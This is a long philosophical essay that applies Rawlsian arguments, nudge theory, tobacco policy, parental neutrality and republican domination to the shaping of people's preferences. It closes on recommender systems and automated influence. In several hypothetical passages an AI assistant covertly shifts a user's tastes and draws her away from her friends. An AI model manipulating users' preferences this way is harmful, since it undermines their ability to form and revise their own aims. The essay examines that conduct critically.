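Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, applies this reasoning to religion. A party doesn't know whether the person it represents is a Catholic, a Quaker or an atheist, or whether that person's view is common or rare. It could gamble on letting the dominant religion suppress the others. Rawls thinks this gamble would show that the party didn't take religious convictions seriously, because believers regard their obligations as binding and would not trade them for a higher income. The parties therefore choose equal liberty of conscience. They also choose for their descendants, and a father who secured his son's liberty could defend that choice to him when he came of age.

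In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls gives three reasons why the parties in the original position would protect liberty of conscience. People have convictions that they would not bargain away. They also need to be able to revise their aims, since nobody's present way of life is guaranteed to be the best one for them. And some people want their way of life to rest on their own deliberation, so for them deliberating is part of living well. Rawls has the parties presume that people change their convictions through reason and reflection, and not for the sake of power or wealth, though he admits that this is often false in practice.

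Besides these reasons to reject laws that restrict belief, the same parties would have reason to reject a rule that let people change one another's aims by any method that worked. The carpenter's representative doesn't know whether the carpenter loves his wife, God or chess, only that he loves something. Under such a rule, someone could slip the carpenter a pill that replaced his aims, and he would lose whatever he loved. Someone could also give him a pill that left his aims alone but made him unable to reconsider them, and if they were mistaken he would never find out. Both pills threaten him whatever his aims are, so his representative can see the danger without knowing them.

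Rawls comes close to saying this himself. He writes that the parties have a highest-order interest in how institutions shape all their other interests, including the most fundamental ones. They want people to form their first allegiances, and to keep up their later devotion, under free conditions. This helps with Enoch's example of the woman who goes hungry for her husband and sons. The argument from commitment applied to her devotion as much as to Ruth's love of her garden. But the parties can distinguish the two, because they would not accept a society that trains girls to go hungry before they are old enough to question it.

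Rawls also discusses a case much like the pill in the coffee. Two people of sound mind hold different religious or philosophical beliefs, and some psychological process would convert each to the other's view. Neither wants this, but both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterwards. Rawls says nobody may put them through it. Others may override a person's wishes only when her reason or will has evidently failed, and even then they must follow her settled aims as far as they know them. So the parties might let a doctor treat Steven's depression against his wishes if it had destroyed his judgement, but they would not let anyone convert the carpenter to chess on the grounds that he would be glad of it later.

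### A benefactor who is always right

Harsanyi used a veil of ignorance before Rawls did, and he drew a utilitarian conclusion from it. His chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone in society and picks the rule with the highest average satisfaction. Such a chooser could therefore accept secret influence if it always made people more satisfied.

A Harsanyi-style chooser and Rawls's parties can disagree about whether to let people secretly change others' aims. In an invented example, everyone has a satisfaction of 60 if this is forbidden. If it is allowed, nine people in ten rise to 80, and the tenth falls to 20 because their benefactor makes a mistake. The Harsanyi-style chooser would allow it because the average rises to 74. Rawls thinks the parties have no grounds for assuming they are equally likely to be any of these people. He also argues that when the stakes are this high and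 the odds unknown, they should compare options by their worst outcomes, so they would forbid it because 20 is worse than 60.

If the benefactors never blunder, everyone gets 80. The worst outcome under the permissive rule is then better than 60, so caution no longer gives the parties a reason to refuse it. Rawls needs to reply instead that the 80 measures the satisfaction the carpenter would get from chess, while the carpenter's representative is there to protect whatever he already cares about. Rawls says that the utilitarian reasoning treats people as *bare persons*, who would accept any aims that gave them enough satisfaction. His own parties represent *determinate persons*, who have definite ends even though nobody behind the veil knows what they are.

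This reply is consistent, but it limits what the original position can prove. Rawls stipulates that the parties have ends to protect, and someone who thinks only satisfaction matters can describe the parties differently and get the opposite result. Rawls says openly that he designed the original position to model a particular conception of the person. The thought experiment shows what people who accept that conception should agree to, but it gives a committed utilitarian little reason to accept the conception itself.

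The parties have a practical reason to refuse, which a utilitarian could share. Rawls requires principles to be general, so they may not contain proper names or descriptions rigged to pick out one person. The parties therefore can't license one particular benefactor, even an infallible one. They would have to license a whole class, such as people who sincerely believe they are helping, and that class includes the zealot who drugs the carpenter. Licensing only those with a good record would require someone to judge the record, and the people whose aims have changed are poor witnesses because they now judge by the tastes the benefactor gave them.

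### Publicity

Rawls has the parties assume that everyone will know which principles they chose. This excludes any principle that works only while people are ignorant of it. Rawls rules out Plato's Noble Lie, a myth that would persuade citizens to accept their places in society, and promoting a religion one doesn't believe in to preserve a social order that would otherwise collapse. A utilitarian government also may not raise satisfaction by teaching its citizens a morality other than utilitarianism.

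Rawls's condition applies to principles, not to every act they allow. Everyone can know and accept a rule that permits surprise parties, although each party has to stay secret until the guest arrives. The father who leaves a novel on the kitchen table would fail if we applied the same test to each influence, much as Colburn does, but citizens could just as openly accept a rule that lets fathers do this.

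The parties should therefore ask whether people could live with a publicly known rule that let companies secretly change what their users want. Such a rule seems much harder to accept. Once people knew about it, they could not tell whether a company had caused a new enthusiasm. The woman with the AI assistant might wonder whether she really liked her evenings online. Some people would give up assistants, including ones that would have helped them.

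The publicity test does not, however, rule out influences that work in the open. Viewers of the soft-drink campaign know its purpose, but repeated exposure may still make them like the drink. A government could even announce a propaganda campaign in advance and find that it still worked. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a principle is acceptable, though failing it counts against the principle.

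### Self-respect

The argument can also be supported by appeal to self-respect, which fits the announced propaganda campaign better. Rawls thinks self-respect may be the most important primary good. A person has it when she is convinced that her plan of life is worth carrying out and confident that she can carry it out. People who lack it sink into apathy, so the parties would accept almost anything to avoid the social conditions that undermine it. Since people's self-respect normally depends on the respect of others, the parties would also want institutions that express such respect publicly. Officials who announce that they will change citizens' aims by propaganda instead convey that they consider those aims mistaken and would rather not argue about it.

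Self-respect is a weaker basis for objecting to a single secret influence. If the person never finds out, she may feel as confident as ever. Some manipulation would increase her self-respect, as when a friend secretly gets a timid man to take pride in his poetry. Whether publicly permitting manipulation damages self-respect depends on how people react to it. Companies have openly tried to shape tastes for generations, and most of their customers don't seem to have concluded that their plans are worthless.

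The woman with the assistant may have a more specific complaint. Rawls holds that people need at least one community of shared interests in which others affirm what they do, even if outsiders would not admire what the group achieves. If her friends were that community, the assistant removed a support for her self-respect when it drew her away from them, whether or not she knows how it happened. A group she met online might replace them, but chats with the assistant probably would not, because on Rawls's account the affirmation has to come from people she esteems in turn.

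### Keeping people from changing

People can also lose control over their aims by being kept from changing them. In the essay sequence *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann (2023) argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, roughly those that people direct themselves.

Ammann imagines a society that keeps people from pursuits that might change their values. Its authorities might stop the cello pupil from studying Beethoven's late quartets. This would leave her preferences as they were, yet Ammann considers such a society authoritarian, because its members cannot determine the shape of their own lives. Ammann then appeals to the veil of ignorance, arguing that people who designed a society without knowing their place in it would protect everyone's freedom of "value self-determination", which includes the freedom to undergo legitimate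 changes. Ammann also draws on Kant to argue that anyone who wants this freedom for herself should want it for others too. John Stuart Mill provides another argument. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should leave themselves room to change their minds.

Ammann appeals to the veil of ignorance very briefly, and the argument needs a premise from Rawls. Not knowing her place in society gives someone a reason to protect the freedom to revise her aims only if she already cares about that freedom more than about, say, comfort. Rawls supplies the premise by having the parties represent people whose aims matter to them and might be mistaken. The argument then supports Ammann well, because a person who cannot correct a mistaken aim is badly off whether someone drugged her or hid every alternative from her.

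Rawls wants people to have adequate conditions for forming and revising their aims, but says it would be absurd to maximise the number of times they deliberately affirm them. So some obstacles to changing one's aims wrong nobody. For example, it is no injustice to the cello pupil that the town is too small for a concert hall.

A commenter on Ammann's essay rejects its starting point and argues that people's *terminal* values, the things they want for their own sake, are the ones they don't want to change. On this view, what Ammann calls value change is only a change in *instrumental* values, which people hold for the sake of something else. The commenter concedes that real people are too confused and inconsistent to have fixed terminal values, but thinks they should work out what theirs are and never let them change.

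That concession weakens the objection. People who are still working out their terminal values need to be able to change their minds, and someone who settles on the wrong ones has the most to lose by keeping them. The commenter's objection is stronger in the case of a woman who has thought hard about her faith and wants to make sure she never loses it. Rawls allows her to submit in conscience to a religious authority she may not question, but the law will not enforce her submission, and she remains free to leave.

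### Value collapse

Ammann is especially concerned about value capture, which can prevent change without prohibiting it. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people with rich and subtle values who enter a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical, versions of those values, which then dominate their reasoning. Examples include step counts, likes on social media and grade point averages.

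Ammann builds on a related idea of Nguyen's, *value collapse*, which explains why people find it hard to recover. What people value affects what they notice. A student who cares about learning may notice a puzzling footnote or a classmate's odd question. Once she measures her learning by her grades, she focuses on whatever raises them. The footnote might have shown her that grades leave something out, but she no longer reads footnotes, so she is less able to discover that she is valuing the wrong thing.

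Ammann expects AI systems to make this worse, because they pursue a stated target more effectively than people do and because people will use them in more parts of life. For example, a firm might give an AI system its criteria for screening job applications. A human screener might come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm should be looking for something else, or even that it has advertised the wrong job. The system rejects such candidates more reliably than a person would, so the firm learns nothing from them. In another example, George asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it chooses based on his current tastes, he is less likely to find one he would have to learn to love.

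The parties would have some reason to care about George, since a person who never encounters an alternative can hardly revise his aims. But he is not a victim of manipulation, and an assistant could help him just by occasionally offering something unfamiliar. Ammann accepts that technology might help people refine their values, and that numbers are useful for comparing things as different as a student's work in mathematics and in history. Spelling out a value also does not always narrow people's attention. Ammann presents value collapse as a tendency and supports it with examples rather than measurements, so its size is unknown.

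### Companies, churches and friends

Even if the parties would reject a rule that allowed manipulation, their choice does not obviously bind a soft-drink company. They choose principles for the basic structure of society, and Rawls lists the rules of private associations as a separate subject. A company does not become part of the basic structure just by being very influential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that religion, which profoundly influences people, is not part of it, because societies can cooperate without religious institutions. The same reasoning would exclude AI assistants, at least so far, because societies can also cooperate without them.

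The argument applies to companies indirectly, through the law. The rules of property and contract belong to the basic structure, and parties who want people to form their aims under free conditions have reason to care what those rules let companies do. Rawls lets associations such as churches run their internal life as their members wish, provided that the members have a real choice about whether to stay. A monastery may spend years teaching a novice to want less, but it may not stop him from leaving. By analogy, the law could allow an assistant to shape its users' tastes as long as they can easily stop using it. The analogy is imperfect because the novice knows that the monks are trying to change him, while users may not know that the assistant is shaping their tastes.

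For individuals, the parties would also accept a natural duty of mutual respect. Rawls says this duty requires people to be civil to each other and ready to give reasons for what they do, especially when they override someone else's claims. Someone who drugs the carpenter's coffee overrules him without explanation. The father with the novel can probably satisfy the duty, since he could tell his son about the trick a year later and they might both laugh. So the duty is less strict than a ban on secret influence, and it applies to friends and employees as well as governments.

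### One taste at a time

The argument is weakest against an influence that changes a single taste and leaves the person able to reconsider it. Rawls's remarks on advertising illustrate this. He observes that in markets dominated by a few firms, products often barely differ, and firms use slogans and eye-catching photographs to get people into the habit of buying. The soft-drink campaign is an example. Rawls recognises that such advertising is meant to influence preferences, but he objects that much of it is wasteful and does not say that the buyers have lost a basic liberty. He suggests that the legislature might limit spending on it through taxes or by enforcing agreements between firms.

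Rawls's silence fits his account of the basic liberties. *What Are Basic Liberties?* interprets him as counting a liberty as basic when it is necessary for the social conditions in which people can fully exercise the two moral powers. People can work out how to live even if nothing protects them from soft-drink advertisements.

But the parties choose general rules, and a rule that permits one small change permits many. Suppose a thousand companies are each allowed to secretly alter one of a woman's tastes. No single change damages her ability to reconsider or affects anything she is devoted to. Even so, ten years later she may have different friends and a different idea of what is worth doing. She could have reversed any change she noticed, but nobody has enough attention to notice them all.

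The parties therefore have some reason to limit the total influence on people's preferences, even when each influence is harmless by itself, much as a government limits small discharges into a river. This reason gives a person no special complaint against the company that made her like its drink. But an AI assistant that helped with most of her decisions could make a thousand such changes by itself, and she would then have a complaint against the company that ran it.

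## Liberals who defend shaping some preferences

A government that limited the small influences of a thousand companies on the woman would itself shape what she wants, because it would decide which influences reached her. Rawls could not object to all shaping of preferences, since he thought an economic system creates wants as well as satisfying them, and he relied on upbringing to give citizens the sense of justice that keeps just institutions going. His theory therefore needs an account of which kinds of shaping are acceptable.

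### Judging institutions by wants they helped to create

In section 41 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls tries to avoid judging an economy either by how well it satisfies people's wants or by an ideal of what people should be like. An economy that led people to want whatever it sold would easily pass the first test, and citizens disagree about the ideals needed for the second.

The parties in the original position know only that the people they represent want primary goods, so the principles they choose don't depend on the wants a particular economy produces. In a caste society, for example, many people may have come to like ruling or being ruled. Rawls says we never need to ask whether these desires are strong enough to justify autocracy, since the principles exclude it. A utilitarian can also favour some patterns of wants over others, because some lead to more satisfaction, but which pattern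 is best then depends partly on what people want at the start.

Rawls thinks a just society should shape some of its members' desires. He thinks it should discourage desires that people can satisfy only through injustice, and that it won't last unless it teaches its members to want to act justly. This gives him what he calls a partial ideal of the person, which requires citizens to be just but leaves open whether they are devout, ambitious or fond of music.

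Rawls admits that his account of primary goods rests on psychological assumptions that may be wrong. People in a market society might learn to want ever more income, and philosophers there might mistake this desire for a universal one. Rawls can answer that citizens need income whatever their ends are. That is a good reason to want a decent income, but a weaker reason to think more is always better.

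### Moral education and indoctrination

A woman who has always felt that she must not cheat on her taxes may wonder whether the feeling is just a compulsion when she learns that her parents and teachers instilled it before she could question it. Rawls thinks that in a just society she would get a good answer. She would have accepted the principles behind the feeling in the original position, along with the kind of upbringing that makes people act on them. Her teachers would have given her as much of the reasoning as she could follow at each age, and would not have exploited her weaknesses to make her useful to the people in charge. As an adult, she could work out the case for paying taxes without relying on her teachers' authority.

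On this account, moral education differs from indoctrination partly in what people teach and partly in how they teach it. Rawls holds that a pupil's later gratitude isn't enough to justify the teaching, just as a convert's later acceptance doesn't justify a forced conversion.

The woman's education shaped the judgement she now uses to assess it, so Rawls has to rely on the argument from the original position being sound, whoever taught it to her. If the argument is unsound, her gentle and well-reasoned upbringing gave her a false morality that she is poorly placed to detect. Philosophers also disagree about how firmly teachers may press such an argument. Michael Hand claims that teachers can, without indoctrinating children, try to persuade them that a particular contractarian morality is justified. Clayton and Stevens challenge that claim in *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*,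 beginning with the weight Hand puts on the idea of reasonable disagreement.

None of this justifies the cello lessons, because justice doesn't require anyone to love music. A liberal needs a different argument to defend shaping more than a person's sense of justice.

### Nudges and the line between means and ends

Many liberals accept *liberal neutrality*, the principle that the state should not act in order to favour one permissible conception of the good over another. Rawls thought that free people will always disagree about religion, work and family life. A government that promoted one view would be ruling some citizens for reasons they could reasonably reject. *Perfectionists*, by contrast, think the state may promote ways of life because they are good. Neutrality limits the reasons a government may act on. It can't require laws to affect every way of life equally, since any school system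 or marriage law makes some ways of life easier than others.

*Means paternalism* seems to respect this limit, because it steers people for their own good toward ends they already have, without changing those ends. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is broken. Someone who holds him back helps him get what he wants, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges in a similar way. Many workers want to save for old age but never get round to it, so a government can have employers enrol them in a pension automatically and let them opt out.

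In *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, Kniess objects that governments shape ends as well as means. Sunstein discusses compulsory fuel-economy labels on new cars. The labels inform buyers, but they also draw attention to fuel use rather than speed or design, and buyers may come to care more about fuel economy. Sunstein concedes that this may be paternalism about ends, but thinks it is too modest to worry about.

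Kniess asks what makes this influence modest. The preferences could be trivial, as a taste in cars may be, but governments also decide whether pupils must opt into religious education or opt out of it. The influence could also be weak. Sarah Conly, who defends coercive means paternalism, says that the way someone presents a choice doesn't change people's deepest ends. This is plausible for a single choice, since a conservative Christian won't change her mind about abortion because a pollster rewords the question. But over a lifetime, even people's support for democracy depends partly on the political system they live under.

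Sunstein argues that governments can't avoid influencing choices and so may as well influence them for the better. But governments can't avoid influencing people's ends either, so the same argument seems to justify steering those too, which he wanted to rule out. If he rejects the argument for ends, he must also reject it for choices. He could still defend nudges by their benefits, but he could no longer say that critics have no alternative.

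Even pure means paternalism, in which a government only serves people's existing preferences, can have odd results. Kniess imagines a society whose customs give most people a taste for unhealthy food, though some occasionally fail to act on it. Such a government would nudge these people back toward the unhealthy food, and so help pass the custom on to their children.

Kniess suggests treating firm and malleable preferences differently. The government may help people satisfy a firm preference if the preference is compatible with justice and the help doesn't shape future preferences in ways that leave people with fewer primary goods. Where preferences are still malleable, the government should steer them in ways that protect those goods. But these goods can conflict. Labour laws, for example, can encourage people to prefer either more leisure or more spending. Kniess thinks citizens should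 settle such priorities by democratic debate. This is somewhat circular, because the laws shape the citizens who debate them. Kniess replies that free discussion can also change people's preferences, which is a fair answer as long as citizens hear serious criticism of the habits their laws have encouraged.

### Nudges that a Rawlsian can accept

Moles (2015), in *Nudging for Liberals*, defends nudges for a narrower range of purposes than Thaler and Sunstein do. For Moles, a nudge is a deliberate arrangement of choices that people can easily resist. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong objects that paternalism disrespects citizens by treating them as unable to run their own lives. Moles replies with the example of Ana, who takes Karl's phone when they go out drinking because she expects him to make calls he will regret. She treats Karl as less capable than herself if she keeps her own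 phone, but only admits a shared weakness if she leaves both at home. Nudges are like the second case because they respond to weaknesses that people in general have. Ana may still seem to show too little respect for Karl's self-control, but Rawls says only that citizens can pursue their ends sufficiently well, not perfectly.

Moles also answers the charge that nudges are manipulative. Telling people that potatoes contain L-ascorbic acid, which is just vitamin C, would be manipulative because it would make them reason worse. Placing food at eye level exploits a tendency people already have, which Moles calls *cognitive opportunism*. Printing the sugar content in bold does neither, because it draws attention to a relevant fact. Moles thinks that even manipulative or opportunistic nudges can be permissible if people can easily resist them and the goal is legitimate.

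On this view, a government may influence people to get them to do their duty or to help them act on their own settled aims. For example, it may tell people that most of their neighbours pay their taxes, and it may counteract racial biases that people don't know they have. It may even nudge Catholics who want to abstain from sex before marriage but keep failing, if everyone else can easily ignore the nudge. But it may not promote family life on the grounds that family life is worthwhile, even if that is true.

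The cases of two smokers test this view. Robin thinks the pleasure of smoking outweighs its drawbacks, and he doesn't regret it when he gets cancer. Betty wishes she didn't smoke, but she values the struggle against temptation, even though she usually loses. A ban would override both smokers' conceptions of the good. Moles thinks a nudge would not, because they could easily resist it.

This reply works for Robin because he already knows what he wants. It works less well for a girl of fifteen who has never thought about smoking. If shops keep cigarettes out of sight, she could still easily ask for a packet, but she won't if hiding them has kept her from ever wanting one. Moles's argument therefore gives more support to nudges that serve people's existing aims than to policies meant to stop an aim from forming.

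### The case for tobacco control

Many tobacco policies aim to change what people want. *Denormalisation* makes smoking less socially acceptable through advertising restrictions, taxes and public health messages. *Endgame* policies try to end smoking almost entirely, for example by banning sales to anyone born after a certain date, as the British government proposed in 2023 to create a "smokefree generation". The World Health Organization puts deaths from smoking at over 8 million a year. In *Shaping People's Preferences*, Kniess argues that liberals should support such policies while admitting this aim.

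Some liberals try to avoid that admission. They may appeal to the harm that smokers do to others, but a ban on smoking in public places prevents much of it, and smokers' early deaths may save the public money. They may say that most smokers wish they could quit, but some of these smokers also don't want the government to discourage smoking, and taxes and stigma may have helped to produce their regret. They may argue that most smokers started young and underestimated the risks, but people also choose careers and spouses without full information, and few people think the government should correct those choices. They may point out that former smokers are mostly glad they stopped, but if a government nudged people into an official religion, they might be glad of that too.

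Kniess's own argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The social environment shapes people's preferences, and the government sets the legal framework for that environment.
2. A government that leaves preferences to the market has therefore also made a choice, which it must justify.
3. It can justify its choice without ranking ways of life, by appealing to *generic goods*, such as liberty, wealth and health, that people need for almost any plan of life.
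4. When an influence on preferences threatens these goods, the government should counteract it, provided that it strikes a reasonable balance between them and uses acceptable means.
5. It owes this to future people as well, because today's arrangements will shape what they want.

The legalisation of same-sex marriage illustrates the opening premise, because hostility toward gay and lesbian people fell in several countries partly as a result of the law making their relationships seem normal. Tobacco shows what can happen when a government does not intervene. The industry invented much of modern marketing and sold cigarettes to boys as daring and to girls as empowering. A liberal who wants people to form their preferences independently has little reason to let tobacco companies shape them.

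The concern for future people draws on the idea of responsibility for ends. If citizens have to live within a fair share, it is unfair to bring them up with tastes that a fair share can't satisfy. Kniess applies the same reasoning to health. When governments discouraged footbinding, the people who gained most were perhaps the girls who would otherwise have grown up wanting it. Kniess argues that such a policy doesn't judge anyone's ends to be inferior, because future people don't have ends yet.

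Health isn't on Rawls's list of five kinds of primary goods. Rawls called it a natural primary good, which institutions influence but don't directly distribute. Kniess can include it because his generic goods can also be *capabilities*, the economist Amartya Sen's term for people's real freedoms to do and be certain things, such as to be well nourished. Kniess wants to secure enough health for people to pursue their plans, not as much health as possible.

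Since people need other goods besides health, Kniess weighs the policies from the standpoint of each group they affect. Adults who don't smoke lose very little if they can't start. In New Zealand, researchers found that 3.1 per cent of people aged 20 to 24 took up smoking, and fewer than 1 per cent of those over 34. Future people gain a great deal in health and money, and probably few of them will miss cigarettes, just as few people now miss duelling. Current smokers have the strongest complaint. They may suffer withdrawal, lose a ritual they share with friends, and feel that society looks down on them. But a ban by date of birth lets them keep buying cigarettes, and public campaigns can criticise the industry instead of its customers.

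Kniess concludes that these policies can probably be justified, mainly by the interests of future people, who outnumber current smokers if we count enough generations. This argument is awkward for a Rawlsian, since Rawls objected to letting many small gains outweigh a serious loss to a few. Kniess also gives a better reason, which is that smoking is most common among disadvantaged people, so they would gain most from its decline.

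### Is this neutral toward a committed smoker?

Robin also has a use for health, but he thinks it matters less than smoking. So he could accept the list of generic goods and still reject how the government balances them.

Suppose that smokers score 6 for health and 9 for freedom when the law lets them smoke, and 9 and 7 under a complete ban. If the two goods count equally, the ban scores higher, by 16 to 15. If freedom counts double, as Robin thinks it should, allowing smoking scores higher, by 24 to 23. Anyone assessing a policy that trades one generic good for another has to weigh the two, and the list of generic goods doesn't include weights.

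Kniess recognises that people weigh these goods differently, and leaves the hard cases to democratic debate. Robin may then lose the vote to people who care more about living long. Kniess could reply that the government still hasn't said that a long life is better than a pleasant one, only that citizens need health for most plans. That keeps the government's reasons neutral in one sense, but the fact that most people rank health higher is not a neutral reason why it should outweigh Robin's freedom in this case.

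This doesn't defeat the date-of-birth ban, since Robin can go on smoking. It is harder to say how far the argument extends. A monk who takes a vow of poverty gives up nearly all his wealth, and some people die mountaineering. A government could try to keep future people from wanting to do either, and could say that it was taking nothing from anyone. Kniess can answer that discouraging a commitment needs a stronger justification the more central it is to people's conceptions of the good, as religious commitments usually are. This is plausible, but officials would then have to judge how much an activity would have mattered to people who will now never take it up. That judgement is fairly easy for cigarettes, because so many smokers regret starting.

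### Whether parents must be neutral too

Kniess says that future people have no formed ends for policymakers to judge. Parents who raise a child in their religion could make a similar argument, since a baby has no convictions for them to override. Kniess assumes that parents have wide scope to do this, but Clayton (2013) argues in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* that they don't.

Clayton starts from an ideal of independence, under which people should set their own ends rather than have others set them. People don't choose the state they are born into, and it forces them to do things, so it should act only on principles that its citizens can endorse whatever their religion. Children don't choose their parents either, and parents also force them to do things and influence their values at least as much as the state does. Clayton concludes that parents should be neutral in the same way.

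A child can't yet object to her upbringing from considered convictions, but Clayton points out that she can when she grows up. People who think freely about religion come to different conclusions, so parents can't know whether their daughter will later reject the faith they gave her. Since they can raise her well without teaching her a religion, they should not take that risk.

Clayton forbids *enrolment*, which means trying to make a child believe in and practise a particular religion or other controversial view of how to live. It includes baptising her and encouraging her to pray, and atheists also enrol their children when they teach them to reject religion. Enrolment is wrong even if the child also learns to think for herself and could leave the faith later. The parents' aim matters a great deal. If two families serve meat, one for a balanced diet and the other to raise committed meat-eaters,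 only the second enrols its children. In the later book *Independence for Children*, Clayton adds that religious schools should be phased out.

Parents should still give their daughter the knowledge and reasoning skills she needs to choose her own ends, and introduce her to different ways of life. Clayton thinks they should also give her a sense of justice, even though she might grow up to reject that too, because people's claim to independence depends on their treating others decently. For example, if the only way to save a drowning child is to push Arthur into a pond, we may push him, even if he sincerely believes he has no duty to help.

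Clayton and Kniess can therefore agree about cigarettes, since a child needs health to pursue whatever ends she later chooses, while disagreeing about church. The cello lessons are a harder case for Clayton. The teacher seems to be enrolling her pupil if she is trying to make the girl devote her life to music, but not if she only wants her to know what music is like. But a teacher who tried not to hope that her pupil would love music might be a worse teacher, and it is hard to see what the girl would gain.

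Some critics think that parents who hold back leave others to influence their children. *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (Hohl 2025) cites Tim Fowler's argument that such children may fall prey to consumer culture. This resembles Kniess's objection to leaving tobacco to the market. Clayton has a partial answer, because parents may show a child alternatives to commercial culture without trying to convert her to one of them.

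Hohl accepts that parents should respect their children's independence but denies that this requires neutrality. Clayton compares enrolling a child to giving a man in a coma a nose job instead of waiting until he can decide. Hohl replies that children, unlike the patient, are awake. They ask questions about God at four or five, and they form values long before they can reason as adults do. Parents may therefore try to convince their children, as long as they don't try to control what the children end up believing. They must encourage questions, tell the truth and respect other views, and they may not punish disagreement or make a child profess what she doesn't believe. They must also make sure that people they don't control have a significant influence on her values.

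Hohl thinks these conditions rule out religious schooling designed to produce believers, and conditioning a child through routine prayer and churchgoing. Clayton could still object that a five-year-old usually believes what her parents tell her, however politely they put it. That is why the outside influences matter so much. A girl who hears her grandfather disagree with her parents about God at least learns that the question is open.

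### Communities and their children

Communities also try to pass on their values. A village might ban billboards because its people love their quiet streets and want their children to love them too. The philosopher Jonathan Schonsheck criticised laws that a majority passes to keep its own preferences from changing. *Children and community* (1996) replies that a community's preferences can change even if no individual changes his mind, because older people die and children grow up wanting other things. It argues that there is nothing intrinsically wrong with a community influencing what those children want.

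That is a modest claim, and Rawls would have to accept some version of it, since he wants each generation to teach the next a sense of justice. But it doesn't show that a community may pass on whatever it likes. On Kniess's view, the village could ban billboards to protect its children's health or to keep advertisers from exploiting them, but not simply on the grounds that its way of life is better. Clayton would object if the village's aim were to make the children share that way of life.

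Hohl's conditions concern parents, but they also suggest that a community should not control everything its children learn from. A village that bans billboards still leaves its children with books, visitors and relatives in the city. If it also controlled the school, the library and the internet connection, the children would have few ways to learn from people outside the village.

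## The objection from unequal power

A village council that controlled the school, the library and the internet connection might stock good books, leave most websites open and never try to change what anyone wants. A villager could still object that her tastes, and her children's, depended on the council's goodwill. On the egalitarian view, much preference shaping is objectionable because one party has unchecked power over what others come to want, even if each single influence is harmless.

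### Depending on someone's goodwill

The view owes much to republican political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome. The Romans considered a slave unfree even if his master let him do as he liked, because he could do so only with the master's permission. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) calls this *domination*. One agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere at will in her choices, whether or not it ever does. Pettit's modern example is an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out about the government. Even when he lets her say what she likes at election time, she still depends on his permission.

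Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. He says people are protected enough from it when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

The idea needs some adjustment before it applies to preferences. For Pettit, interference means removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or credibly threatening to do so. A company that made hikes sound more dangerous than they are would be interfering. But the AI assistant told the woman nothing false about hikes, and she could still go on them. To object to the company's power over her, we have to count changing how she ranks her options as interference.

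With that addition, the view may condemn too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a similar worry about gifted persuaders, who could talk the gullible out of their savings. Nobody wants the state to suppress eloquence. One reply is that a power dominates only if its holder could use it without penalty. This reply works for savings, since fraud is a crime, but not for tastes, because the law rarely punishes anyone for changing another person's tastes. A better reply is that an eloquent neighbour has little control over his listeners, who can answer back, ask someone else or avoid him.

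Niko Kolodny, Pettit's main opponent in the paper, thinks the deeper complaint is about being another person's inferior. As Pettit explains Kolodny's view, only a human being can be someone's superior, and the weaker party must register the other's power in some way. On this view, a company could not subordinate the woman, and neither could an executive whose power she never noticed. Pettit's account fits hidden influence better because it allows that people can be dominated without knowing it, but it requires the dominating party to know about its power. So a company might not dominate anyone until it checked whether its assistant could change what people want, which seems too lenient.

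### Automated influence

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar apply a related idea to technology in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022). *Automated influence* is their term for using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with interventions meant to shape their behaviour. Examples include online advertising, recommender systems and newsfeeds. Critics usually object that these systems violate privacy, exploit users and manipulate them. Benn and Lazar distinguish two versions of each objection. The *interactional* version concerns what a company does to a particular user, and the *structural* version concerns the social arrangements that result from all these interactions.

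The interactional objection about privacy is that companies infer sensitive facts, such as a person's sexuality, from innocuous ones, such as the music she plays. Benn and Lazar doubt that this wrongs her in itself, because her listening record is partly the company's, since she produced it by using the company's service, and there is nothing wrong with merely drawing a sound conclusion from properly obtained facts. Companies also say that users consent, but this consent does little to justify the practice. A model may need data from only about a fifth of the population to make predictions about everyone else. Once enough people have shared their data, a woman who withholds hers gains almost no privacy, and her only real alternative is to stay off the internet.

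The structural objection is that automated influence makes it profitable to record everything. People fill their homes with devices that watch them, and whoever can combine the recordings gains power over everyone else. Benn and Lazar mention the ride-hailing company Uber's "God View", a display of every customer's location that its chief executive at the time used as a party trick. They think a society in which some people have such a view of others is less free and equal, even if most of the people being watched never suffer for it.

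Benn and Lazar define exploitation as using an advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get terms that the other party would refuse if the two were more equal. A single user has little ground to complain of exploitation, because her data is worth almost nothing by itself and she gets a free service for it. Benn and Lazar compare users to millions of people who each own one piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle, where every piece has many duplicates. A collector who buys a full set and does the work of assembling it doesn't obviously exploit any one seller.

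As a group, though, users have produced extremely valuable data, and the companies decide what happens to it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Apple and Google had location data that could have helped governments understand how the disease spread, and their executives decided how to weigh privacy against public health. If users could bargain together, they would probably demand more of the money and more say over such decisions. Personalised services make it harder for users to bargain together, because each user sees something different and thinks of her dealings with the company as a private matter.

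Benn and Lazar accept that some targeting manipulates people by exploiting their weaknesses, but they think online advertising has little effect on most individuals. The structural objection is about what they call *stochastic manipulation*, which is unlikely to change any one person but predictably changes a group. In a hypothetical election, 5,020,000 people plan to vote for one candidate and 4,980,000 for the other. A campaign targets the first group with messages that have a one in 200 chance of switching each person's vote. About 25,100 people switch, and the second candidate wins by roughly 10,200 votes. Whoever ran the campaign decided the election, even though each targeted voter had a 99.5 per cent chance of being unaffected.

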